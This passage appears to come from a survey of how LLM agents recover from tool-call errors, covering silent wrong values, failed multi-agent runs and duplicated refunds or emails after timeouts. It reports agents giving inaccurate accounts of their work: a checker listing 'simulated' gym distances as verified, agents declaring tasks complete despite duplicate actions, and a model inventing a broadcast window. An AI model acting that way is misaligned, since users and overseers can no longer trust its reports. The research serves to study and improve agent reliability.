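Their detailed results are less clear-cut. Scores dropped by more than 12 points in only 8 of the 27 combinations of model and argument error. The average drop was about 9 points for argument errors and 5 for wrong tools. GPT-4o lost only 2 to 3 points on argument errors. The largest losses were in open models that had to recover from a wrong value, such as InternLM2.5-7B, which lost 23 points. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but wrong values remain hard to repair.

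### Errors that produce no message

When a tool accepts a wrong value, the agent gets no error message to react to. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built the *RITE* benchmark to test whether agents notice such values. It draws on nine e-commerce workflows, covering tasks like recommending products and planning live shopping broadcasts. Each test gives the agent the record of a partly finished task to continue. The record comes in three versions that differ in one place, which contains the correct value, a plausible wrong value that fits the schema, or an obvious failure.

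There are 167 such sets, and ten models attempted all of them. Completion rates ranged across models from 72 to 83 percent with the correct value, 51 to 56 percent after an obvious failure, and 28 to 40 percent with the silent error. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on silent errors, at 40 percent. All ten models completed more tasks after an obvious failure than with a plausible wrong value, which is a good reason for tools to reject doubtful arguments instead of guessing what they mean.

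Only 20 of the 167 planted values were in a tool's arguments, and there is no separate recovery rate for them. The other 147 were in a tool's results, from which an agent could copy them into later calls. The success rates are probably too low, because the language model that graded the answers was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 runs, human reviewers accepted 89 answers and the model accepted 69. The comparison between the three versions is more reliable, since the same model graded them all.

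The models noticed the silent error and acted on it in only 21 to 34 percent of runs. Repeating the original call would have returned the correct value, but they called that tool again in only about 9 percent of runs. When a model noticed the error, it succeeded in 66 percent of runs if it called the tool again and in 39 percent if it didn't.

In one test, the record of an article the user had read changed from finance and stocks to pets and cats. GLM-5.2 concluded that the user liked pets. It then looked at the user's videos, found nothing about finance and took this as support, although it found nothing about pets either. It recommended cat food and litter.

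Zhang and colleagues also tried instructing three models to question every tool result before using it. All three detected more errors and repeated more calls, but success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all. In another test, Qwen3.6-35B recovered the correct start and end times of a broadcast, then made up a ten-minute window and answered from that instead.

The same problem appears in longer runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. For instance, a checking agent noted that some gym distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

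These runs contained errors of every kind, including fabricated arguments. Agents passed placeholders such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to tools that then reported success. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually replanned or retried. None of these responses fully removed the wrong belief or value, so the same error often returned in a different form.

Agents may act on contrary evidence more than a tenth of the time, because the sample contains only failed runs and leaves out every run that an agent rescued by noticing its mistake. A Claude model also did all the labelling, and no human checked its labels. Still, the 68 runs show that many failures were detectable from the record alone.

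### Retrying a call that changes something

Correcting a rejected call is usually safe, because a tool that checks its arguments first has not done anything yet. After a timeout, the agent can't tell from the message whether the call took effect. If it sent a refund, the refund may have gone through, may have failed, or may still be in progress.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services for tasks such as charging customers, sending email and publishing posts. When the action had gone through but the reply was lost, leading models duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked for the result before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

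Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. If the first request never arrives, the agent must eventually send another to finish the task. If the first request is merely delayed until after the agent would resend, the agent sees the same thing, so it resends too, and both requests go through. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

The usual remedy for duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request. The service carries out each labelled request once and returns the original result for any repeat. When every action in the test accepted such keys, agents used them in 98 percent of runs, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. When the client software automatically repeated failed calls without telling the model, the share of tasks completed with no duplicates fell from 72 to 50 percent.

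Duplicates are also easy to miss, because the agent reported that the task was complete in 90 percent of the runs that had one. Finding a second refund would usually take a check of the final state, like Agent-Diff's.

Correcting an argument complicates the use of keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes computing the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the arguments and the approximate time. Suppose a refund of 40 euros times out, and the agent then notices that the right amount is 36. The corrected call gets a new key because its arguments differ, so the service treats it as a separate refund and may pay both. If the agent reuses the old key, a payment service that follows the rules in Li's test rejects the call because the amount has changed. After that error, the agent can look up the first refund before sending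 more money.
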